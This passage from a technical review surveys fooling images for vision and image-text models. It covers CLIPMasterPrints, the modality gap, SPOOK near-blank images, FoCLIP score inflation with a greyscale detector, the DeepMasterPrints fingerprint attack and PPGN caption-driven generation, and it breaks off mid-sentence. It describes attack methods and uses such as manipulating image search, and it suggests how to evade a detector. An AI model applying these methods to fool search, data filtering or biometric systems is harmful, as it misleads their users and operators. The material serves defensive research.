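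A black image is a convenient baseline because it has no detail for a model to misread. Noise is a less neutral baseline. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) reports that image encoders from the DINO family produce spatially coherent patterns in their features when given pure white noise. These encoders have no language decoder, so the finding doesn't show that a vision-language model would describe objects in noise.

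None of these tests of vision-language models searched for an image that would raise the score of a chosen description. It is still unknown how easily a search starting from noise could make a current model produce the description. Researchers could run this experiment on models with public weights, such as Qwen3-VL, because they can use the weights to compute the gradient of the log score with respect to the image. Commercial models are harder to test this way. Hong and Quan excluded them because their measurements needed the probability of every word in the vocabulary at each step.

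Qwen3-VL's high refusal rate on black images is only weak evidence that it would resist such a search, because Meinke and Hein found that a detector can recognise plain noise and still fail on optimised noise.

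## Fooling models that match images with text

Searches for fooling images have gone further with image-text matchers such as CLIP than with captioning networks. Even real photographs score far below the highest score a matcher can give, so a fooling image can outscore every real picture of its target.

With $g(x)$ for the vector of an image $x$ and $f(c)$ for the vector of a caption $c$, the cosine score is

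$$s(x,c)=\frac{g(x)\cdot f(c)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert f(c)\rVert}$$

Its maximum is 1, but a photograph and a caption that fits it well reach only about 0.3, an angle of about 73 degrees.

CLIP works with such low scores because its training only rewards it for scoring the right caption higher than the others. The training uses a softmax to compare the captions after multiplying each cosine by 100. If a photograph scores 0.30 with the right caption and 0.18 with each of 999 others, the softmax gives the right caption a probability of 99.4%, so raising the 0.30 towards 1 would gain almost nothing.

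### The modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, computed CLIP's vectors for 5,000 photographs and their captions. When scaled to length 1, the vectors all lie on the surface of a sphere, but the image vectors occupy one region and the text vectors another. The centres of the two regions are 0.82 apart. They named this separation the modality gap.

They trace it to two causes, one of which is that a network with random weights already maps all its inputs to vectors that point in nearly the same direction. In an untrained ResNet, the vectors of two images have an average cosine similarity of 0.99. CLIP has separate encoders for images and texts, so image vectors and text vectors start out in different narrow cones.

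The other cause is the training loss. When Liang and colleagues moved the two sets of vectors closer together, CLIP's loss went up. They also trained two models from scratch. The gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in one, and from 0.04 to 0.75 in the other, where they had almost removed it before training.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes it to contrastive training alone, because a gap remained in a simulation without the other suspected causes. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) show that the loss is already close to zero once every image is nearer to its own caption than to any other, so training can stop pulling the two sets together before they meet. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reports that models like CLIP often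 still have a pronounced gap.

The gap accounts for only part of the low scores. For vectors of length 1 with score $s$, the squared distance is $2(1-s)$, so a score of 0.3 corresponds to a squared distance of 1.4. The distance between the two centres contributes $0.82^2\approx0.67$, slightly less than half of that. The rest comes from differences between individual photographs and their captions, presumably because a short caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows.

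### One image for many captions

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, suspected that the limit of about 0.3 applies only to natural images. If so, a search among unnatural ones might find a single image that beats the real pictures for many captions at once. For captions $c_1,\dots,c_n$, their search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\min_k s(x,c_k)$$

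Each step improves the score of whichever caption currently fits worst. If the loss used the average score instead, the search could produce an image that scores well on a few captions and poorly on the others.

They tried three kinds of search:

- Gradient ascent from a random image, for 1,000 steps.
- An evolutionary search that needs only CLIP's scores. It does not evolve pixels but 7,056 numbers, which the image decoder of Stable Diffusion turns into a picture. With 31 candidates in each of 18,000 rounds, it scored about 560,000 pictures.
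- Gradient ascent from an existing picture, changing each colour value by at most 15 levels out of 255. People can still recognise the original picture, so the result is closer to an adversarial example than to a fooling image.

The first test used ten famous paintings, with their titles and artists as captions. The table shows the range of CLIP's scores.

| Image | Caption | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
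| Real painting | Its own title | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Real painting | Another painting's title | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Random noise | The ten titles | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Gradient search from noise | The ten titles | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Evolutionary search | The ten titles | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Gradient search from a picture | The ten titles | 0.45 | 0.49 |

CLIP gave *Guernica* a score of 0.29 for its own title and artist, and gave the image that began as noise 0.54. That image scored at least 0.22 higher than every painting. The evolved image's lead was much smaller, and it tied with *Las Meninas* to two decimal places.

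It may seem odd that one vector can be close to the titles of ten very different paintings. The explanation is probably that texts, too, lie in a fairly narrow cone. If $n$ vectors of length 1 all have a cosine of $\rho$ with one another, a vector through their middle has a cosine with each of them of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

For ten captions at right angles to one another, this is only 0.32. With $\rho=0.5$ it is 0.74, and with 1,000 captions it is still 0.71. Liang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.51 between captions in the final layer of CLIP's text encoder. Once a search has moved an image's vector among the text vectors, extra captions should therefore lower its scores only slightly.

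The image from the gradient search scored 0.24 with the caption "Random noise image", which the search had not targeted. Actual noise scored higher, at 0.28, so the search had not simply moved the image closer to all text.

Freiberger and colleagues then made images for 25 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and compared each image's scores with those of real photographs of the classes. The image from the gradient search outscored 99.92% of the photographs, which is all but one of the 1,250 validation photographs (50 per class). The evolved image outscored 97.92%, and the altered picture outscored 99.76%.

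The three images also outscored between 74% and 89% of the photographs across the 975 classes that the search had not targeted. Freiberger and colleagues attribute this to related meanings among the classes. To test this, they made images for half of the narrower terms under "dog", "vegetable", "motor vehicle" and "musical instrument", and the images scored nearly as high on most of the other half. This fits their explanation, but it would also happen if the search had raised the scores of most nouns. Scoring the "dog" image against the vegetable terms would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

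The scores declined slowly as the number of targets grew. An image aimed at all 1,000 classes still scored as high as or higher than most real photographs. The method also worked on two newer matchers, BLIP and SigLIP. A CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder was somewhat harder to fool, although the image made for it scored about as high as real photographs.

### Defences for image-text matchers

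If the gap leaves room for fooling images, narrowing it should help. Liang and colleagues had already described a simple way to do so, although they did not claim that a smaller gap was desirable. Let $\Delta$ be the average image vector minus the average text vector. Each image vector $u$ and text vector $v$ then becomes

$$u'=u-\lambda\Delta,\qquad v'=v+\lambda\Delta$$

Freiberger and colleagues chose $\lambda=0.25$ to preserve as much of CLIP's accuracy as possible. This value halves the distance between the centres before any rescaling. The table gives the share of real photographs that each image outscored on its 25 target classes.

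| Search | Original CLIP | Same image, narrower gap | New image made for the narrower gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, from noise | 99.92% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Evolutionary | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% |
| Gradient, from a picture | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% |

The old images failed almost completely, as one would expect if they had gained their scores by crossing the gap. Suppose that a fooling image's vector lies level with the texts along $\Delta$, while photographs lie 0.82 away. Halving the gap moves the photographs closer to the texts but pushes the fooling image past them. Ignoring the rescaling, the photographs gain about 0.25 in cosine and the fooling image loses about 0.08, which would more than erase a lead like the one in the painting test. Measuring where the images' vectors lie along $\Delta$ would test this explanation.

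The last column is the fairer test of the defence, because those searches took the change into account. They still produced images that outscored roughly 40% to 60% of the real photographs. That may not be enough to put the images at the top of a list of search results, so the defence helps somewhat. But each image had to match 25 captions, and an attacker who needs to match only one has an easier task.

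Narrowing the gap may have other benefits. Chowers and colleagues found that it made several matchers' answers more stable when noise was added to the vectors or the vectors were rounded. It also improved accuracy on reworded texts. None of these tests involved fooling images. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which narrowing the gap after training could make a model worse at its tasks. Chowers and colleagues avoid this by moving the text vectors only at right angles to the differences between them, which does not change how captions rank for each image.

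Freiberger and colleagues also tried two defences similar to those for classifiers. In one, they trained CLIP to match a special "off-manifold" label to noise and to evolved fooling images. The old fooling image then scored poorly, but a newly evolved one scored about as well as real photographs. Fooling images evolved against classifiers with an extra class had produced a similar result.

The other defence was a separate network trained to spot pictures altered by the gradient search. It was right on 99.01% of a test set in which half the pictures were altered. However, the altered pictures in the test came from the same procedure as those in training, and none were optimised to evade the detector.

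### Captions for nearly blank images

SPOOK (Gupta et al., 2026) applies SPOOF's hill climbing to image encoders. It starts with a white canvas and makes 50,000 attempts to increase the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and a chosen target.

Gupta and colleagues ranked 1,000 targets by how well they matched an image, and counted the search as successful if the intended target came first. The CLIPMasterPrints test instead compared how well an image and real photographs matched a caption. Gupta and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on two sets of targets. For ImageNet, the targets were prompts such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel". For Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, each target was the average vector of one photograph's captions. They also tested DINOv3, an encoder that learned from images alone, using the average vector of 50 photographs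 from each ImageNet class as a target.

| Encoder and targets | White canvas | SPOOK image | Real photographs | Colour values changed | Target ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, ImageNet prompts | 0.176 | 0.331 | 0.267 | 0.29% | 94.1% |
| OpenCLIP, Flickr30k captions | 0.177 | 0.351 | 0.340 | 0.28% | 87.6% |
| DINOv3, ImageNet averages | −0.036 | 0.537 | 0.580 | 0.61% | 85.8% |

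The first three columns of numbers are mean cosine similarities with the target. For the ImageNet prompts, the search changed only about 440 of 150,528 colour values, so the picture is a white square with at most a few hundred coloured specks. Its average score was still higher than that of real photographs of the class.

As a control, Gupta and colleagues changed the same number of colour values at random places to random levels. The target then came first in 0.1% of cases, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000. For OpenCLIP, these random specks lowered the average cosine similarity below that of the empty canvas.

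The success rate depended heavily on the starting canvas. With the ImageNet prompts, it fell from 94.1% on white to 35.3% on black and 0.1% on random noise. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a noisy background drowns out the few changes that the search makes. But Freiberger and colleagues also started from a random image and reached 0.54 on a similar model by following the gradient, so the failure on noise more likely comes from changing one colour value at a time than from the noise itself.

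SPOOK images also do not seem to be faint versions of their targets. When Gupta and colleagues gradually blended one with a real photograph of the same target, the score often dropped sharply before it recovered near the photograph. If both pictures raised the score through the same features, the blend would probably keep most of that score.

DINOv3 was fooled even though it has no text encoder, so the modality gap cannot be necessary for fooling an encoder with an image that shows nothing. Attacks also succeeded on smaller and larger versions of DINOv3, at rates of 96.5% and 72.5% respectively.

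The gap may still make fooling easier. On DINOv3, the average SPOOK image scored slightly below real photographs, whereas on OpenCLIP it scored above them. Attacks on OpenCLIP also succeeded much less often when the target was an image vector instead of a text vector, at 27.8% on ImageNet and 41.2% on Flickr30k. Gupta and colleagues think that texts may be broader targets than individual images, which would produce the same difference even if the gap played no role.

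Chowers and colleagues prove that their proposed shift, which narrows the gap, keeps captions in the same order for any image vector, including that of a fooling image. The shift would therefore not stop SPOOK images from retrieving their captions. At best, it protects a system that instead ranks images for a caption.

SPOOK images have two serious weaknesses. They rarely work on another encoder, even a close relative. When Gupta and colleagues showed images made for one OpenCLIP model to another that divides pictures into larger squares, the target came first in 1.1% of cases. In the opposite direction it was 0.4%. (Something does carry over, because the target's median rank was 176 in the first case and 321 in the second, compared with about 500 for guessing.)

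SPOOK's fooling images are also fragile. In a sample of 64 images for ImageNet prompts, ordinary JPEG compression reduced the success rate from 93.8% to 14.1%, and cropping away the outer tenth of the width and height reduced it to 4.7%. For the Flickr30k captions, the success rate was 3.1% after compression and zero after cropping. Many websites compress or resize the pictures that people upload, which would stop most of these images from working. But SPOOK scored only the exact image during its search. Nguyen and colleagues scored ten crops of each image in 2015 and still found fooling images, so a search that scored compressed or cropped copies might find images that survive these changes.

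### Inflating an automatic score

Developers also use the cosine to judge how well a generated image fits its prompt, and in this role it goes by the name CLIPScore. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FoCLIP*, set out to inflate it. Their search starts from a picture of sunflowers and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s(x,c_i)+\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_i\,s(x,c_i)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pixel}}$$

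The first term raises the average score over $N$ captions. The second penalises differences between the captions' scores, so it has a similar effect to the minimum in Freiberger and colleagues' loss. The third penalises pixel values outside a chosen range.

On the same ten painting titles, the average score reached about 0.66, and the score for "Mona Lisa" reached 0.709. Chen and colleagues say the image also keeps its visual quality. The loss does little to ensure this, because its pixel term keeps values within the range but does not keep the picture close to the original.

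They then noticed that the scores collapsed when they converted the pictures to greyscale. The score of an optimised picture fell by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the originals. This led to a detector that measures the average change

$$D(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|s(x,c_i)-s(\mathrm{grey}(x),c_i)\right|$$

and flags a picture if both $D(x)$ and its ratio to the original score exceed set thresholds. On original and optimised photographs from 25 ImageNet classes, it was right 91% of the time.

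Chen and colleagues suggest that CLIP relies heavily on colour, but SPOOK images lose their high scores just as easily when they are compressed, cropped or blurred. The more general explanation is that the search tunes each image to exact pixel values, so almost any change lowers its score.

Chen and colleagues also argue that evading the detector would be difficult, because an attacker would have to keep the score high while keeping the change small. However, an attacker could search using only shades of grey, so that the conversion changes nothing and $D(x)$ is zero. It is an open question whether such a search can reach equally high scores. The researchers doubt that the detector would work on every kind of attack, particularly where the optimised and original pictures have similar scores.

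### Exposed uses and the fingerprint precedent

The same cosine determines which pictures an image search returns for a query and which captioned images are kept as training data. LAION-400M, an open collection of 400 million captioned images, was filtered this way using CLIP. In both cases the software may act on the score without anyone looking at the picture, so a fooling image can get through even though a person would spot it at once.

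Freiberger and colleagues describe three possible attacks on image search. Someone could bury pictures of a censored topic under fooling images, make an advertisement the top result in searches for rival brands, or fill the results for many queries with rubbish. An attacker might only need to upload a few images or put them online for a search engine to collect. These attacks are conjecture. The experiments show only that fooling images outscore real photographs in research collections when the researchers run their own copies of the models.

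An image in a real search system would also have to keep its high score after whatever processing the system applies. Freiberger and colleagues found that blurring any one square of their images lowered the score by 0.1 to 0.2. The image that scored 0.54 could lose that much and still score higher than most of the paintings, but the evolved image, which scored about 0.33, could not.

Gupta and colleagues suggest checking a picture with several different encoders, or comparing its score with a caption that another model writes for it. SPOOK images transfer weakly between encoders, so using several looks promising against existing SPOOK images. It is less clear whether this would still work if a search targeted all the encoders together, as Nguyen and colleagues did with three classifiers.

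CLIPMasterPrints take their name and evolutionary search from an earlier attack on fingerprint readers. In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) trained a network to turn 100 numbers into a picture of a fingerprint. They then evolved the numbers so that one print would match as many people as possible. The result looks like a fingerprint, unlike a fooling image, which people cannot recognise, but it matches far too many fingers.

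The attack exploits the small sensors on phones, which capture only part of a finger. A phone therefore stores several partial prints and unlocks if any of them matches. The experiments used 12 per finger. If the matcher wrongly accepts 0.1% of partial prints, and the 12 comparisons are independent, an ordinary wrong finger would unlock the phone about 1.2% of the time. Bontrager and colleagues' best print matched 23% of the people in the dataset at that setting. If the matcher wrongly accepts 1%, the two figures are about 11% and 77%.

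The tests used commercial matching software, so they come closer to a working attack than anything yet shown for CLIP. But they compared digital images. To unlock someone's phone, an attacker would still have to turn the picture into an artificial fingertip that the sensor accepts, which Bontrager and colleagues suggested might be possible.

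## Generating images from a caption with a captioning network

Nguyen and colleagues encountered fooling images again in 2016 while trying to generate images from captions. Their method, Plug and Play Generative Networks (PPGN), is an early form of caption-driven synthesis, which searches for an image that a recogniser scores highly for a given text. They also gave the search a model of what real images look like, but this did not entirely prevent fooling images.

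Newer image generators have superseded PPGN. Current text-to-image systems learn from large collections of images paired with text, and diffusion models have been the popular choice since 2020, according to the encyclopaedia article *Text-to-image model*. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2024) describes one such model, which has two text encoders. PPGN instead used an already trained captioning network to search for an image that matched the caption. PPGN itself had no text encoder and was not trained on captions.

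### A realism term and a caption term

Let $y$ be a fixed caption and $x$ an image. The aim is to draw images from $p(x\mid y)$, the distribution of images that go with the caption. A captioning network gives only $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of the caption given the image. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$p(x\mid y)=\frac{p(x)\,p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}\propto p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

The caption stays the same throughout the search, so $p(y)$ is a constant and drops out. Nguyen and colleagues call the result a "product of experts", because an image has to score highly on both factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

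In a hypothetical example, a captioning network gives a caption a probability of only 5% for image A, which looks like a photograph, but 99% for image B, which is a meaningless pattern.

| Image | $\log p(x)$ | $\log p(y\mid x)$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100 | −3 | −103 |
| B | −160 | −0.01 | −160.01 |

A search that uses only the caption score picks B. A search that uses the sum picks A, which is about $6\times10^{24}$ times as probable as B. Multiplying the caption term by a weight $w$ changes A's score to $-100-3w$ and B's to $-160-0.01w$. The scores are equal at $w=60/2.99\approx20$, and B scores higher when $w$ is larger. A model of realistic images therefore keeps the search from picking unrealistic ones only if the caption term doesn't outweigh it.

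### The three-term update

To draw images from this distribution, Nguyen and colleagues adapted Langevin sampling. This method moves a little way up the gradient of the log probability, adds some random noise and repeats. The log probability has two parts, so its gradient does too. With a separate multiplier for each part and for the noise $\xi$, which has standard deviation 1, the update is

$$x\leftarrow x+\epsilon_1\nabla_x\log p(x)+\epsilon_2\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)+\epsilon_3\,\xi$$

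The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the image towards realistic images of any kind, and the $\epsilon_2$ term moves it towards a higher score for the caption. The last term adds noise with standard deviation $\epsilon_3$, so the search keeps producing different images instead of converging on one.

Standard Langevin sampling uses one multiplier for both gradients and ties the amount of noise to it. The form that Nguyen and colleagues started from also rejects some steps after comparing $p(x)$ before and after. They could not compute $p(x)$, so they accepted every step. They also set the three multipliers by hand, which they found worked better. The project page for *Plug & Play Generative Networks* calls these "manually tuned ratios". As a result, the method no longer draws from $p(x\mid y)$ as Bayes' rule defines it. The ratio $\epsilon_2/\epsilon_1$ acts like the weight $w$ in the example.

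A search for a fooling image is the case $(\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2,\epsilon_3)=(0,1,0)$, which has a term for the target but none for realism or noise. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the search behaves the same way if one keeps the realism term but assumes that all images are equally likely, so that static is as probable as a photograph, because the gradient of $\log p(x)$ is then zero everywhere. L2 decay, the simplest of the hand-made regularisers from 2015, is the case $(\lambda,1,0)$ with a bell curve for $p(x)$.

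This account also changed which gradient the search follows. The 2015 search climbed the confidence itself, whereas Bayes' rule calls for its logarithm. The two gradients point the same way but differ in length:

$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\frac{\nabla p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

For a caption whose initial probability is 1 in 260,000, like the one about the dog on the red car, the plain gradient of the probability is 260,000 times shorter than the gradient of its logarithm. A search that used the plain gradient with an ordinary step size would barely change the image at first.

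### Searching codes instead of pixels

The update needs a model of realistic images. The first version of PPGN used a model of pixels, which worked badly. The pictures grew blurry and changed only slightly over hundreds of steps. The other versions kept an idea from the group's previous method, DGN-AM, which Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) presented in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. DGN-AM changes a short list of numbers, called a code, rather than changing pixels directly, and a generator network turns the code into a picture.

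The codes come from AlexNet. When AlexNet processes a photograph, its first fully connected layer produces 4,096 numbers that summarise the whole picture. The generator learned to reverse this step and rebuild the photograph from the 4,096 numbers. Its training combined three goals:

- The rebuilt picture should match the original pixel by pixel.
- It should produce similar activity to the original in an earlier layer of AlexNet.
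- A second network, the discriminator, should not be able to distinguish it from a photograph.

Without the third goal, the pictures came out blurrier.

A code has 4,096 numbers and an image for AlexNet has 154,587, so the generator can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible images. It very probably can't produce the static that AlexNet labelled a lion, because each pixel in that image varies independently.

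DGN-AM made far more realistic pictures of ImageNet classes than earlier methods did, but the pictures varied little. For the cardoon, a kind of thistle, it kept producing close-ups of one or a few plants against a green background. The paper suggested that the generator could also help make images from text descriptions, and PPGN then did this.

### The denoising prior

DGN-AM had no learned model of which codes are likely. PPGN added one in the form of a denoising autoencoder, a network that receives an input with random noise added and learns to restore the original. Such a network can't say how probable an input is, but it does show which way to go to find a more probable one. If $R(h)$ is the restored version of a code $h$, and the noise in training had standard deviation $\sigma$, then for small $\sigma$

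$$\frac{\partial\log p(h)}{\partial h}\approx\frac{R(h)-h}{\sigma^2}$$

For example, suppose the clean inputs are single numbers that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After adding noise with $\sigma=0.1$, the best guess at the original is $R(h)=h/1.01$, slightly closer to the mean. The formula then gives $-0.990h$, and the true gradient is $-h$.

Nguyen and colleagues compared several versions, judging the results by eye.

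| Version | What the search changes | Source of the realism term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x | Pixels | A denoiser for images | Blurry pictures that hardly change |
| DGN-AM | Code | At most a pull towards zero | Realistic but repetitive |
| PPGN-h | Code | A separate denoiser for codes | Much like DGN-AM |
| Joint PPGN-h | Code | Generator and AlexNet, trained with noise | Better and more varied |
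| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | Code | Generator and AlexNet, trained without noise | The best-looking pictures, nearly as varied |

In the last two versions, the generator $G$ makes a picture from the code $h$, and $E$, the part of AlexNet that produces codes, turns the picture back into a code, $E(G(h))$. If this code is the same as $h$, the realism term is zero. In the noiseless version, the generator never learned to remove noise, so the formula above does not strictly apply to that version. Nguyen and colleagues chose it because its pictures looked best.

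This version used $\epsilon_1=10^{-5}$, $\epsilon_2=1$ and $\epsilon_3=10^{-17}$. The realism term's multiplier was therefore 100,000 times smaller than the target's. This ratio is not quite the weight $w$ from the example, because a version trained without noise has no $\sigma$ to put the two terms on the same scale. Larger values of $\epsilon_1$ did not help. Evolving AI Lab's *Plug and Play Generative Networks*, the instructions for the paper's software, describes the pictures at $\epsilon_1=10^{-3}$ as more abstract, and at $10^{-1}$ as ignoring the class altogether.

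Such a weak term cannot be the main reason the pictures look realistic. Nguyen and colleagues also reran DGN-AM with $\epsilon_1=0$ and got realistic but repetitive pictures. Most of the realism must come from the generator, while the learned prior mainly adds variety.

### One step from caption to code

"Plug and play" means that one can replace the network that supplies $p(y\mid x)$ and keep the rest. For captions, Nguyen and colleagues used LRCN, a captioning network trained on MS COCO. It consists of AlexNet followed by a two-layer LSTM, a network that reads or writes a sentence word by word and keeps a memory of the earlier words. The LSTM's image input is AlexNet's softmax output, a list of 1,000 class probabilities.

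The weights of all the networks stay fixed, and the search starts from a random code $h_t$. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The generator turns $h_t$ into a picture.
2. AlexNet turns the picture into 1,000 class probabilities.
3. The LSTM computes the caption's log score from those 1,000 numbers.
4. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the score back through the LSTM, AlexNet and the generator. The result is 4,096 numbers, one for each number in the code.
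5. The encoder computes $E(G(h_t))$ from the same picture, which gives the realism term.
6. The update adds everything up:

$$h_{t+1}=h_t+\epsilon_1\big(E(G(h_t))-h_t\big)+\epsilon_2\frac{\partial\log p(y\mid G(h_t))}{\partial h_t}+\epsilon_3\,\xi$$

Each step changes only the code. The search compares the picture with the caption only through the 1,000 probabilities.

### What the captions produced

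Nguyen and colleagues report that the images were reasonable in many cases. The pictures changed appropriately when the caption was changed from a red car to a blue one, or from oranges to a pile of oranges. LRCN receives no direct information about colour, so it must have distinguished red from blue through the class probabilities. According to the supplement, the system also drew "tarmac", "silhouette" and "woman" reasonably well, although ImageNet has no such categories.

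Image quality was lower than for ImageNet classes, and the system failed to produce good images for "people" and "giraffe". Some of the other images were fooling images. The software instructions also describe "mixed results", with some words working well and others badly. They list sentences that produce reasonable images, which suggests that a random sentence often would not.

The paper shows that generating images from captions can produce fooling images even with a generator, but not how often this happens. It doesn't report how many captions failed, what scores the fooling images reached, or how those scores compare with LRCN's scores for real photographs. It also doesn't report what anyone other than its authors saw in the pictures.

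A separately trained Inception network gave the intended label to 59.6% of the pictures made from classes, compared with 76.1% of real ImageNet photographs. Only 17.3% of the CPPN patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved for AlexNet in 2015 kept their label on GoogLeNet, an earlier Inception network, so the generator's pictures clearly depended less on one classifier's quirks. The paper does not report a similar check for the pictures made from captions, such as scoring them with a second captioning network.

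Nguyen and colleagues attribute the failures on people and giraffes to the lack of those categories in the generator's training set. That can't be a sufficient explanation, because "woman" isn't a category either. They also used PPGN with a classifier of places and got realistic alleys and hotel rooms, though the training set had no categories for those.

Faces may be a separate difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues had already found that DGN-AM drew human and animal faces badly even without captions, though PPGN drew many kinds of human face when it targeted a unit in AlexNet that detects them. Giraffes pose another problem because AlexNet has no output for them. LRCN has to infer a giraffe from the probabilities of other classes, so the search can succeed with any image that produces those probabilities.

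### Conflicting words, an easily fooled captioner and depth

Nguyen and colleagues suggest three causes for the problems with captions. They did not test any of the causes separately, and only one explains fooling images well.

The first suggestion is that a caption sets 10 to 15 targets at once, one for each word, and their gradients may conflict. DGN-AM offers some support for this. When Nguyen and colleagues searched for an image that activated the units for both "bell pepper" and "candle", one could dominate, producing a picture of a pepper with no candle. They fixed this by penalising the difference between the two activations. The pictures then often combined both targets, though sometimes by merging them, as when a goldfish and a brambling (a small finch) became a red brambling.

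One object should be less likely to dominate the image when the search targets a caption. DGN-AM added up raw activations, which have no fixed limit, so the search could keep gaining from the pepper alone. A word's log probability, by contrast, cannot exceed zero, and its gradient with respect to the word's own logit is $1-p$, where $p$ is the word's probability. A word at 0.9 therefore has about a tenth of the gradient of a word at 0.02, so the search shifts towards words that are still improbable.

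More importantly, conflicting gradients would produce pictures with low scores. They may explain why some captions gave poor pictures, but they are unlikely to explain fooling images. A fooling image scores highly for its caption, so the search found something that suits all the words.

The second suggestion, that LRCN is itself easily fooled, does explain the high scores. It is also very plausible, because LRCN gets all its information about the image from AlexNet, which the 2015 experiments had fooled in several ways. Nguyen and colleagues propose adding priors on the step from image features to language, and trying other captioning networks.

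But this can't fully explain the difference between captions and classes, since the class pictures also relied on AlexNet and came out better. One possible reason is that a class search pushes a single probability towards 100%, and the generator was trained on over a thousand photographs of nearly every class. Matching a caption may require an unusual mixture of probabilities that few real photographs produce. The search would then have to use codes on which the generator had little training. Measuring how far the final codes are from those of real photographs would help test this.

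The last suggestion is that the combined depth of AlexNet and LRCN weakens the gradient on its way back to the code. The DGN-AM paper had raised the same possibility to explain why its pictures were worse for the 22-layer GoogLeNet and a 50-layer ResNet than for a close relative of AlexNet. But those two networks also differed more from the encoder than AlexNet's relative did, so the experiment could not separate the two explanations.

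The softmax between AlexNet and the LSTM may be a more specific weak point than depth. LRCN takes AlexNet's class probabilities as input, and a softmax output barely responds to its own logit when it is close to 0 or 1. The derivative is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a class at 50% but only 0.0001 for a class at 0.01%. A search for a class avoids this problem by taking the logarithm of the softmax output. A caption search can't, because the LSTM needs the probabilities themselves. If the caption needs a class that AlexNet currently rates at 0.01%, the gradient for raising it may be 2,500 times smaller than at 50%. A captioning network that uses an earlier layer of its encoder would avoid the problem.

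A weak gradient, like conflicting words, would leave the caption with a low score. It could explain bad pictures, slow searches and failures on particular words, but a search that reached a high score evidently had a strong enough gradient to do so.

### Why the generator did not rule out fooling images

The supplement to the PPGN paper discusses why the generator produces such good pictures. The discriminator makes each rebuilt picture sharper by pushing it towards real photographs. The two matching goals keep it close to the photograph it came from, which prevents the generator from producing only the same few good pictures. Nguyen and colleagues also think it helps that the codes come from a network trained on labelled images, since such codes probably carry meaning.

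All of this concerns codes that come from real photographs. A search can choose any 4,096 numbers, including combinations that no photograph produces, and training doesn't guarantee that those combinations give realistic pictures. In DGN-AM, Nguyen and colleagues limited each number to a range based on its values for real photographs, which "substantially improves the image quality". This improvement implies that not every code gives a realistic picture. The limit is crude, because a code can have every number within its range and still be a combination that no photograph would produce.

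The generator can draw things that are not natural images. To test whether its pictures reflect what a network has learned or merely what the generator tends to draw, the DGN-AM team trained three networks on 2,000 classes each, made up of the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and the same 1,000 with altered photographs. They cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled them for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. For the altered classes, the same generator drew cut-up objects, false colours and washed-out details. This is good evidence that the pictures reflect what a network has learned, but it also means that the generator can produce quite unrealistic images if the recogniser scores them highly.

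PPGN's realism term might have corrected such codes. Nguyen and colleagues found that the generator still drew realistic pictures when they added random noise, up to 20% of the average activation, to the codes of real photographs, and they hoped it would correct unrealistic codes in the same way. But a search optimises the codes rather than changing them at random. Many of Meinke and Hein's detectors handled plain noise but failed completely on optimised noise, and the generator could have a similar weakness.

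The realism term also depends on AlexNet. It measures whether a code stays nearly the same when the generator turns it into an image and the first six of AlexNet's eight layers turn that image back into a code, not whether a person would recognise the image. If the generator can produce an image like Feather and colleagues' metamers, which look like noise but match a photograph's activations deep inside a network, the code could come back almost unchanged, and the term would not correct the image. LRCN processes the image with the same type of network, so a pattern that fools one may well fool the other.

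Even a perfect model of $p(x)$ would not solve the problem completely, because a fooling image only has to be unrecognisable as its target. The model would lower the probability of static and strange patterns, but LRCN could still give a high score for "a giraffe" to an ordinary photograph of dry grass. Both factors in the product would then be high, and the search could stop at that photograph unless $p(y\mid x)$ were improved.

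## Later ways of generating images by raising a caption score

CLIP, released in 2021, provided a much better score for guiding image generation than LRCN's. It works for nearly any text, and its gradient does not have to pass through a list of 1,000 class probabilities. Searches that used CLIP could still produce fooling images, as PPGN's had.

### Searching with CLIP

Like PPGN, the programs VQGAN-CLIP and BigSleep searched the codes of a pretrained generator, but they used CLIP's score. CLIPDraw had no generator and instead drew with Bézier curves (smooth strokes set by a few control points), moving them to raise the score. The CLIPDraw paper warned that without augmentation, meaning random changes to the picture before each scoring, such searches often produce images that are "unrecognizable to humans" (quoted in *CLIPAG*, Ganz and Elad, 2023). Drawing only with curves evidently did not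 prevent this.

Using a generator does not always prevent it either. In *FuseDream*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) started from a picture of a dog made by BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, and searched BigGAN's codes for an image that CLIP would score higher for the caption "A photo of a cat". CLIP's score rose, but the picture still showed the same dog in slightly different colours, which makes it an adversarial example by the definitions used here.

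Their remedy, AugCLIP, replaces the score $s$ of an image $x$ for a caption $c$ with an average over altered copies:

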